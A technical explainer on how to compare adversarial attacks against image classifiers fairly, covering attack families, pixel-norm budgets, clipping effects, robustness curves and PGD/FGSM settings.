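# Comparing adversarial attacks at equal perturbation strength

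## Six kinds of adversarial attack and what equal strength means

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image so that the classifier mislabels it, although the image's true label stays the same. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, usually written δ. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that perturbations too faint to notice could make deep neural networks mislabel images. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) counted over 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since the start of 2018, where their previous survey had stopped.

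Attacks change an image in different ways. Some change every pixel slightly, some repaint one corner, and some rotate the whole image by a few degrees. Any of them can succeed if the change is allowed to be large enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that an attack with no limit on its size should reach 100% success, if only by turning the image into a picture of something else. So the claim that one attack beats another means little unless the sizes of both are given on the same scale.

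### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and returns the label with the highest one. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a network with parameters θ is from the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. Training lowers the loss step by step. At each step, backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute how the loss changes with each parameter, and each parameter then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains this process from scratch.

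An attacker can run the same calculation while holding the parameters fixed and varying the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Computing it directly requires white-box access, or complete knowledge of the network and its parameters. Evaluations usually give the attacker this access, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose beforehand.

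### The six kinds

Single-step gradient attacks use the input gradient once. The standard one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow et al. also used FGSM images for adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. This lowered the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

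Iterative attacks take many small steps. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a small FGSM step and clips the result each time so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure but starts from a random point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard tool.

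Optimisation attacks search directly for a small perturbation. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that applies until the label changes. The attack in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

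A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every image. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first reported such perturbations in 2016.

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image that the attacker can change freely, like a sticker placed in the scene, while the rest of the image stays the same. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced it in 2017.

Spatial transformation attacks move pixels rather than adding to their values. Logan Engstrom and colleagues used plain rotations and shifts in 2017. In 2018, Chaowei Xiao and colleagues used a smooth warp that can move each pixel by its own short distance.

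Of the six kinds of attack, FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are search methods, whereas "universal", "patch" and "spatial" describe what the attacker may alter. An attacker can use PGD to make a patch. Comparing PGD with a patch attack therefore conflates differences in how well the attacker searches with differences in how much freedom the attacker has to alter the input.

### Two ways of posing the attack

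An attacker may ask how much harm fits inside a limit. For a chosen budget ε and a dissimilarity measure D, which is any function that gives a distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, a fixed-budget attack looks for

$$\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y).$$

FGSM, BIM and PGD are of this type. Their natural summary is the attack success rate: the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors within ε. Mądry and colleagues put this maximisation inside the training loop. In their account adversarial training solves

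$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where S is the set of perturbations open to the attacker. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer one fits the network to withstand it.

Alternatively the attacker may ask how small a change will do. A minimum-distortion attack looks for

$$\min_{x'} D(x,x') \quad \text{such that the classifier's label for } x' \text{ is not } y.$$

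DeepFool and the targeted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, work this way. Because these attacks have no fixed perturbation budget, the natural way to summarize their results is with a typical distance, such as the median.

A single curve contains both summaries. For each image let d(x) be the smallest size at which the attack succeeded, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier was already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of all N test images that survive:

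$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,].$$

Plotting this against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) caution in *Adversarial Frontiers* that an attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so d(x) can overstate the true minimum but never understate it. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one.

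A success rate is the height of the curve at a chosen ε, and a median distance is the ε at which the curve reaches 50%. A success rate for one attack and a median distance for another do not show which attack is stronger. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one attack fools 70% of images at ε = 8 and another has a median distance of 5, both measured as the largest change to any pixel on the usual 0–255 scale. At ε = 8, the second attack fools at least half of the images and possibly all of them. At ε = 5, the first might fool anywhere from none to 70%. Either could be stronger at either budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list this mixture of metrics among the reasons why results from different papers are hard to compare.

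Mean distances can also mislead, because researchers often average only over successful attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested several versions of the penalty term on MNIST, aiming each time at the wrong label that was hardest to reach. One version had a mean Euclidean distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones. Another had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on every image.

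The DeepFool paper contains an early comparison that mixes the two formulations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the smallest perturbation that DeepFool found for each image separately. For FGSM they chose one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images. On GoogLeNet, a classifier of ordinary photographs, FGSM's average perturbation was about 25 times as large. DeepFool very likely does find smaller perturbations, but part of that factor arises because FGSM used an ε large enough for hard images on the easy ones too. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by searching, image by image, for the smallest ε at which FGSM succeeded. The same search gives a distance per image for any fixed-budget attack. Converting in the other direction is even easier, since it only requires sorting the distances from a minimum-distortion attack and counting how many fall below ε.

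### When the curves cross

Even when both attacks are measured on the same scale, which one is stronger can depend on the perturbation size at which they are compared. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly. To fool it on these images, attack A needs perturbations of size 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 14, while attack B needs 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8.

| Budget ε | Robust accuracy under A | Robust accuracy under B |
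|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% |
| 14 | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 4, attack A fools four images and attack B fools two. At ε = 8, B fools every image and A fools only six. The median ε needed to fool an image is 6 for both attacks. The mean, which equals the area under the whole curve, slightly favors B, at 6.0 against 6.5 for A (lower is better). A is the better attack if ε must stay at or below 5, and B is better from 6 until both have fooled every image.

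Real attacks do this too. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. BIM did better below ε = 48 and then stopped improving, while FGSM kept reducing accuracy, almost to zero by ε = 128. FGSM's lead at large ε means little, because its noise makes the picture unrecognisable to people as well. An image with no recognisable content is no longer an adversarial example in the sense defined above, so a comparison needs an upper limit on perturbation size.

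The ranking of defended models also changes with ε, and the evidence for this is broader. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under the Euclidean norm, 17 of 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, moved by at least five places. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed treating robustness as a function of ε for similar reasons. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that either the choice of threshold or the choice of distance can bias a ranking, and recommended the curve as the standard tool. The drawback is the computation required, because a good curve needs a near-minimal perturbation for every image.

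### What has to be equal

A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same dissimilarity measure, model, images, goal and amount of computation, and gives both attackers the same knowledge of the image. Keeping the last five equal is mostly a matter of running the comparison carefully.

- The model has to be the same network with the same weights. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, left robust accuracies anywhere from 0 to 67.8% on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested, all at a largest pixel change of 8/255.

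- The images have to be the same, and so does the way of counting them. If a classifier gets 80% right before an attack and 40% after it, the success rate is 50% of the images that the attacker had to work on. The formula in Cinà and colleagues divides by the whole test set and counts the existing errors as successes, which gives 60%. Nor does a budget carry over between datasets: Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read MNIST digits under noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

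- The goal matters more than one might guess. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, with ε free to take any value, FGSM reached the easiest wrong label on 100% of images, a randomly chosen one on 42%, and the hardest on none.

- Computation is the number of queries, where each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one. FGSM needs a single gradient. BIM, as Kurakin and colleagues ran it at ε = 16, took 20. Some attacks also restart or tune themselves internally, which adds queries that a plain step count misses. The code deserves a check as well: Cinà and colleagues found that one attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on their measure of closeness to the best known result.

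- An attacker who computes δ for the image at hand knows more than one who must fix δ before seeing the image. A universal perturbation that fools fewer images than PGD at the same ε has not necessarily come from a worse algorithm. It is an answer to a harder problem.

The dissimilarity measure is the hardest of the six to equalise because the six kinds of attack change different things. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance then in use matched human perception perfectly, even though they were comparing only attacks that add values to pixels. FGSM changes each pixel by ε, so the largest single change describes it well. A patch can swap black for white inside its borders and leave everything outside alone, which makes it as large as a perturbation can be when measured by its largest change, though it may be tiny when measured by the number of pixels it changes. Akhtar and colleagues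 point out that the common definition of an attack, which bounds the norm of δ, does not cover patches. Such norms describe spatial attacks even less well. If a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes from one extreme to the other, but a viewer would struggle to tell the two pictures apart.

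## Measuring perturbations with pixel norms

An image's list of pixel values has d entries, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so d = 3,072. MNIST digits have a single channel and d = 784. ImageNet photographs, at the usual crop of 224 by 224 pixels, have d = 150,528. The perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and each pixel norm reduces it to one number:

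$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L0 counts the values that change, regardless of how much each changes. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ leaves it the same, and papers differ on whether a pixel whose three channels all change counts once or three times. L1, L2 and L∞ measure the size of the changes, but they differ in how much weight they give to large changes in single values. Suppose one perturbation changes 100 values by 0.1 each, and another changes a single value by 1. Both have an L2 norm of 1, but the first has a larger L1 norm (10 against 1) and a smaller L∞ norm (0.1 against 1).

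### Normalisation and pixel scales

L1 and L2 tend to grow with the number of pixels, so they are awkward for comparing images of different resolutions. Dividing L2 by √d gives the root-mean-square change per value, and dividing L1 by d gives the mean absolute change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that Szegedy and colleagues judged perturbations by the root-mean-square change. Szegedy's group seems to have treated anything up to about 0.1 as too small to change what an image shows.

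In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of the perturbation by that of the image, ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, and averaged the ratio over the test images. The ratio is the same on any pixel scale that starts at zero, but it depends on the image's brightness. A CIFAR-10-sized image of uniform mid-grey (0.5 everywhere) has an L2 norm of 27.7, so a perturbation with L2 norm 0.5 is 1.8% of it, but the same perturbation is 9% of the norm of a uniform dark grey image (0.1 everywhere). Subtracting the dataset's mean from every image, a common preprocessing step, also changes the ratio without changing δ.

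Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in some papers and from 0 to 255 in others. The L1, L2 and L∞ norms of a perturbation are 255 times larger on the second scale, while L0 is the same on both. Some papers use both scales. Mądry and colleagues, for example, trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or 0.031, about a tenth of the MNIST budget. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against attackers who see only a model's output scores, avoids the ambiguity by giving its L2 budgets on both scales, as 255 (or 1) for CIFAR-10 and 1275 (or 5) for ImageNet.

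It is easy to write code that uses an ε meant for a different pixel scale, and the mistake is hard to notice. If pixels range from 0 to 1, ε = 8 does not limit the perturbation. If they range from 0 to 255, ε = 0.03 is a small fraction of one grey level, and saving the image as integers removes the perturbation.

Preprocessing causes a subtler version of the error. Many ImageNet networks expect each channel to have its mean subtracted and then be divided by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. An attack that applies ε = 8/255 to these standardised values changes the original pixels by only about 1.8/255. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a related problem. The preprocessed inputs had a different valid range in each colour channel, but the attack software accepted only one range for all of them. The solution was to reverse the preprocessing after the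 attack, clip to the range 0 to 255, clip again to the L∞ budget, and round to whole numbers. The perturbation can then be measured on an image that could be stored.

### The customary budgets are not matched

A limit on one norm implies limits on the others. The largest squared change is one term of the sum inside L2, so L∞ can never exceed L2. None of the d terms is larger than ‖δ‖∞², so L2 can never exceed √d times L∞. Squaring the L1 sum gives all the squares in L2 plus cross terms that are never negative, so L2 can never exceed L1. Finally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the list of absolute changes and a list of d ones, shows that L1 is at most √d times L2. Put together:

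$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

If only k values change, k can replace d. A perturbation of a single value makes the first three quantities equal. A perturbation that moves every value by the same amount makes the last three equal. FGSM produces such a perturbation as long as no gradient entry is zero and no pixel hits the edge of its range.

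Scionis and colleagues list the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 as 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. On ImageNet, they list 40, 3.0 and 4/255. L0 has no established benchmark. The table below applies the inequalities to each budget, with the extra condition that no value can change by more than 1.

| Dataset and budget | Largest possible L1 | Largest possible L2 | Largest possible L∞ | Change per value if spread evenly |
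|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 ≤ 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.0/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 ≤ 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ ≤ 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet, L1 ≤ 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.07/255 |
| ImageNet, L2 ≤ 3.0 | 1,164 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0/255 |
| ImageNet, L∞ ≤ 4/255 | 2,361 | 6.09 | 0.016 | 4/255 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker with the L∞ budget can produce perturbations 3.5 times as large as the L2 budget allows and 8 times as large as the L1 budget allows. On ImageNet, the corresponding factors are 2 and 59. In the other direction, the ImageNet L2 budget is enough to turn three pixels from black to white, which is far outside the L∞ budget. So the customary budgets are not matched, and the mismatch differs between the two datasets. We therefore can't conclude that an L∞ attack at 8/255 is better than an L2 attack at 0.5 just because it fools more images.

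The budgets are conventions that are useful for comparisons within one norm. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping ε fixed across studies so that new attacks and defences can be compared with old ones. It adds that the exact value matters less, because people mostly cannot see changes below some threshold. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the choice of ε in the literature as often arbitrary. *Random Logit Scaling* departs from the convention by using an L2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, twice the customary value.

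A normalised budget can also look stricter than it is. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) limits the mean absolute change to 4/255, a smaller number than the usual L∞ budget. In plain L1, this is about 48 on CIFAR-10, four times the customary 12, and about 2,361 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, 59 times the customary 40. The paper also caps the change to each value at around 12/255, so the attacker cannot concentrate the change the way an ordinary L1 attacker can.

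Even when budgets in different norms look comparable, the attacks may produce entirely different perturbations. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, chose budgets so that no norm's ball (the set of all perturbations within its budget) contained another's. They then ran PGD in each norm against undefended networks on four datasets and checked which perturbations also fitted inside the other balls. None of the L1 perturbations fitted inside the L∞ ball, nor did any of the L∞ perturbations fit inside the L1 ball. All of the L2 perturbations fitted inside the L∞ ball on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but only 16% did on CIFAR-10.

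### Nominal and measured size

The budget given to an attack is the nominal size of its perturbation. The perturbation that reaches the classifier is often smaller, because the attack may stop short of its limit and because pixel values are clipped to their valid range. If a pixel is already black, for example, clipping discards any part of δ that would darken it.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, tabulate both sizes for three single-step attacks on small fully connected MNIST networks. They measured δ after clipping and averaged the results over 1,000 images. One attack is FGSM, which steps along the sign of the gradient. The other two step along the gradient itself, one scaling the step to a chosen L2 length and the other to a chosen L∞ length. The last column gives the accuracy lost by an undefended network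 that scored 89.3% on clean images.

| Attack | Nominal budget | Measured L1 | Measured L2 | Measured L∞ | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ 4/255 | 7.22 | 0.335 | 0.016 | 8.7 |
| FGSM | L∞ 8/255 | 14.27 | 0.666 | 0.031 | 23.2 |
| Gradient step, L2 length | L2 0.25 | 2.97 | 0.192 | 0.034 | 6.6 |
| Gradient step, L2 length | L2 0.5 | 5.87 | 0.381 | 0.068 | 16.8 |
| Gradient step, L∞ length | L∞ 8/255 | 2.53 | 0.163 | 0.029 | 5.5 |

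At 8/255, FGSM should have an L2 norm of 28 × 0.0314 = 0.88 and an L1 norm of 24.6. The measured norms are 24% and 42% lower, about what would result if 450 of the 784 pixels changed by the full amount and the rest didn't change. Most of an MNIST image is black, so clipping presumably removes the roughly half of FGSM's steps on black pixels that would darken them. The measured L∞ norm hardly changes, because a single full-sized step keeps it at 8/255, so checking only L∞ would miss the loss.

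The two rows with a nominal L∞ budget of 8/255 show a larger problem. The network loses 23.2 points under FGSM and only 5.5 under the gradient step. But FGSM moves nearly every value it can by 8/255, while the gradient step moves one value that far and most others much less, so the gradient step's L2 norm is a quarter of FGSM's. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that their networks faced tests of unequal difficulty at equal nominal ε, and suggest matching on the applied perturbation size in later work.

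Their figures already allow some of that. The two gradient steps have the same direction on any given image, so they should do similar damage at similar L2 norms. At its largest budget, 32/255, the L∞-scaled step has a measured L2 norm of 0.64 and causes a drop of 38.0 points. Interpolating between the L2-scaled step's results on either side of that norm gives a drop of about 37.5 points, so the attacks that looked strong and weak are nearly the same when compared at equal measured L2 norm.

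When an attack is meant to use its whole budget, it is possible to correct for clipping. The obvious remedy is to enlarge δ until the clipped version has the right norm, but enlarging it causes more clipping, so people used to search for the right factor by trial. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, found an exact solution for L1, L2 and every other finite p ≥ 1. They look for the factor η at which

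$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \min\{\,|\delta_i|^p\,\eta^p,\; |c_i - x_i|^p\,\} = \varepsilon^p,$$

where c_i is the end of the valid range towards which value i is moving. Each term rises in proportion to η^p until the value reaches the end of its range, and then stays flat. The sum is therefore a series of straight segments in η^p. The algorithm sorts the values by where they go flat, finds the segment that contains ε^p, and solves for η.

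For example, suppose an image has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), the direction δ raises both equally, and the target L2 norm is 0.4. Without clipping, each value would rise by 0.283. But the first can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping reduces the norm to 0.3. To reach a norm of 0.4 after clipping, the second value must rise by 0.387, since 0.1² + 0.387² = 0.4².

This correction suits random noise and other perturbations with a fixed direction. For an attack that optimises its own perturbation, it is simpler to report the measured size next to the budget. Shirian and Vadaei do this, and their perturbations average between 3.91 and 3.97 out of an allowed 4.0, which rules out exceeding the budget as the reason for their attack's higher success rate. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) equalises size image by image. It takes each successful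 perturbation from an attack with a cap on individual values, measures its L1 norm, and reruns the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. However, it uses only images on which the capped attack succeeded, so the uncapped attack's success rate in the rerun does not describe the whole dataset.

### Why an attack looks best in its own norm

Even when both attacks have the same measured size, the choice of norm affects the result. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to linear and rises by about g·δ, where g is the input gradient. Under an L∞ limit, the δ that raises the loss most moves every value the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is FGSM. Under an L2 limit, the best δ is proportional to g. Under an L1 limit, the best δ puts all of the change into the value with the largest gradient, and changes the next value only if the first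 reaches the end of its range.

For an image with four values and the gradient g = (4, 2, 2, 1), the table shows how much each plan raises the loss per unit of size.

| Perturbation proportional to | Per unit of L∞ | Per unit of L2 | Per unit of L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient, (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| The gradient, (4, 2, 2, 1) | 6.25 | 5 | 2.78 |
| Largest entry only, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

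Each of the three plans wins in the norm it was designed for and loses in the other two. None is a better search method than the others, because each is the exact solution for its own norm.

The same reversal appears in the MNIST measurements of Ismalej and colleagues. At a similar L∞, FGSM at 8/255 lowers accuracy by 23.2 points and the gradient step at L2 0.25 lowers it by 6.6. At a similar L2, FGSM at 4/255 lowers accuracy by 8.7 points and the gradient step at L2 0.5 lowers it by 16.8. The gradient step in the second pair is 14% larger, but interpolating down to FGSM's size still gives a drop of about 14 points. The linear argument predicts the direction of these gaps, but their size may not carry over to other networks and attacks, because the measurements used small networks and single-step attacks.

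### Matching budgets across norms

Sometimes a researcher has an L∞ budget and needs a matching L2 budget. There are several ways to choose one, and their results differ by a factor of two.

| Choice of L2 budget | CIFAR-10, with L∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, with L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal worst-case L2, √d · ε∞ | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Equal volume, common shortcut √(d/π) · ε∞ | 0.98 | 3.43 |
| Equal volume, exact | 0.84 | 2.95 |
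| Customary | 0.5 | 3.0 |

*Equal worst-case L2* sets the L2 budget to the largest L2 norm that the L∞ budget permits. This needs no experiment, but the L2 attacker can then use every perturbation available to the L∞ attacker and many more, so a competent L2 search can never do worse. Goodfellow made a comparison of this kind on MNIST. He argued for L∞ because an L2 ball of radius 3.96 around a handwritten 3 can contain a real 7, while an L∞ budget of 3.96/√784, about 0.14, blocked the attempts to turn one digit into another. Fawzi and colleagues objected that the L∞ region is a tiny part of the L2 ball, so it was bound to contain fewer problem images.

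*Equal measured L2* compares the perturbations that the attacks actually produced, so it accounts for clipping and unused budget. But it gives no fixed conversion between budgets, because the measured size depends on the model. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, whose worst-case L2 is 1.71. The perturbations averaged 1.4 in L2 against an undefended network and 1.64 against one trained on L2 attacks. L2 perturbations of average size 0.83 had an average L∞ of 0.075 against an undefended network and 0.2 against one trained on L∞ attacks. A comparison at equal measured L2 also still favours the attack that optimises L2.

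*Equal root-mean-square change* is equivalent to equal L2 when all the images have the same number of values, so the choice between them matters only across resolutions. The customary L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet differ by a factor of six, but their root-mean-square changes are nearly equal, at 2.3/255 and 2.0/255. The drawback is that root-mean-square change does not show how concentrated a perturbation is. Changing three ImageNet pixels from black to white gives the same root-mean-square change as shifting every value by 2/255.

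*Equal ball volume* gives both attackers regions of the same volume, with neither inside the other. The L∞ ball is a cube with volume (2ε∞)^d. Setting that equal to the volume of an L2 ball gives

$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}+1\right)^{1/d}\varepsilon_\infty \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi e}}\;\varepsilon_\infty \;\approx\; 0.48\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty,$$

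where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Fawzi and colleagues proposed this as one fairer basis for comparing the norms. In the MNIST example it raises the L∞ budget from 0.14 to about 0.3. Araujo and colleagues used it to pair 0.03 in L∞ with 0.8 in L2. The customary ImageNet pair happens to agree with the rule almost exactly, but the CIFAR-10 pair does not, and L1 is nowhere near on either dataset: equal volume would require about 36 on CIFAR-10 and 869 on ImageNet, against the customary 12 and 40.

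In practice, the result is sensitive to how the rule is applied. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses the shortcut √(d/π) · ε∞ and describes it as an overestimate within a constant factor. The radius is only about 17% too large, but volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so on MNIST the L2 ball has more than 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the cube it is supposed to match. The result also depends on how d is counted. The same paper converts 2/255 on CIFAR-10 into an L2 budget of 36/255, which fits d = 1,024, the number of pixels. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses the same formula, which gives 62.5/255 when d counts all 3,072 channel values.

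A deeper objection is that adversarial perturbations do not fall where most of the volume is. Araujo and colleagues proved that an L2 ball and an L∞ cube of equal volume share a vanishing fraction of that volume as d grows. A random point in a cube of half-width 1 has a mean square of 1/3 per value, so its L2 norm is close to 0.58√d, while the ball of equal volume has a radius of only 0.48√d. (Their calculation uses 2/3 instead of 1/3, so their figures exaggerate how small the overlap is, but the theorem still holds.) Yet when they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, 70% of its adversarial examples against an undefended network fell inside both regions, as did 29% against a network trained on L∞ attacks. Croce and Hein observed the reverse for L1. Most of their L1 ball's volume lies inside the L∞ ball, but none of the L1 attack's perturbations did.

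Measured size is therefore the best basis for comparing attacks, provided that the comparison includes at least two norms. If one attack does more damage at both equal L2 and equal L∞, the choice between those norms does not matter. If the order reverses, as it did for FGSM and the gradient step, each attack is stronger under its own constraint. Equal volume is more useful for choosing a pair of starting budgets before any measurements exist.

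## Running gradient, iterative and optimisation attacks at a chosen size

To compare attacks at equal measured size, an evaluator has to know what sets the size of each attack's perturbations. FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) are fixed-budget attacks. DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two later attacks, DDN and FMN, are minimum-distortion attacks. Converting between the two kinds of result mostly requires searching and counting, but several of the algorithms' settings affect the answer.

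### FGSM

With pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM changes the image x to

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big), \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

where the clip moves any value outside the valid range to the nearer end of it.

The sign step follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A perturbation δ then raises the loss by g·δ, the sum of g_i δ_i over all d values. An L∞ budget lets each δ_i lie anywhere between −ε and ε independently of the others, so each term can reach its own maximum. That maximum is ε|g_i|, reached when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The total gain is ε‖g‖₁, the largest possible within the L∞ ball.

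This is also why FGSM puts nearly every pixel at the limit. Once one value has moved by ε, the L∞ norm is ε, and moving all the others by ε doesn't increase it. So a pixel whose gradient is a millionth of the largest still moves by the full ε.

For logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum of the pixels through a fixed curve, the argument is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also noted that if the weights have an average magnitude of m, the sum shifts by εmd, which grows with the number of pixels d even though the L∞ norm of the perturbation does not.

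Deep networks are not linear, and FGSM includes no test of how far from x its linear approximation holds. A larger ε moves the image further in the same direction, to points where the gradient computed at x may no longer show how to increase the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool the network on some images, even at a very large ε.

### BIM and PGD

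BIM and PGD recompute the gradient after each small step. Under an L∞ budget, both use the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which returns the nearest image that the budget allows. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper on detecting adversarial examples, distinguishes the two attacks partly by saying that PGD projects where BIM clips. Under L∞ these are the same operation, since the nearest allowed image comes from clipping each value to within ε of its original and then to the valid range. The difference that matters is PGD's random start, which adds noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε to each pixel value.

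Under an L2 budget, the step is αg/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it has become longer than that.

The step size and the number of steps limit how much of the perturbation budget PGD can use. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, so the perturbation of each pixel value could change by at most 0.4, although the allowed range from −0.3 to +0.3 is 0.6 wide. If the gradient consistently pushes a value upwards, its perturbation reaches +0.3 only if it started above −0.1, and a third of such values start too low. For training on CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, and by the same calculation an eighth of such values cannot reach the limit.

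More steps and more random starts found more errors. The accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. A description such as "PGD at ε = 0.3" is therefore incomplete without the step size α, the number of steps and the number of starts.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, although the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. Some pointed against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM follows. The team took the clustering as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher losses.

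The rows marked "CW" in their results come from running PGD at a fixed ε on Carlini and Wagner's loss function, not from the minimum-distortion attack of that name.

### APGD

PGD with a fixed step size can still do badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that its loss usually stops improving after a few iterations and that its success depends heavily on the step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), requires the user to choose only the number of iterations.

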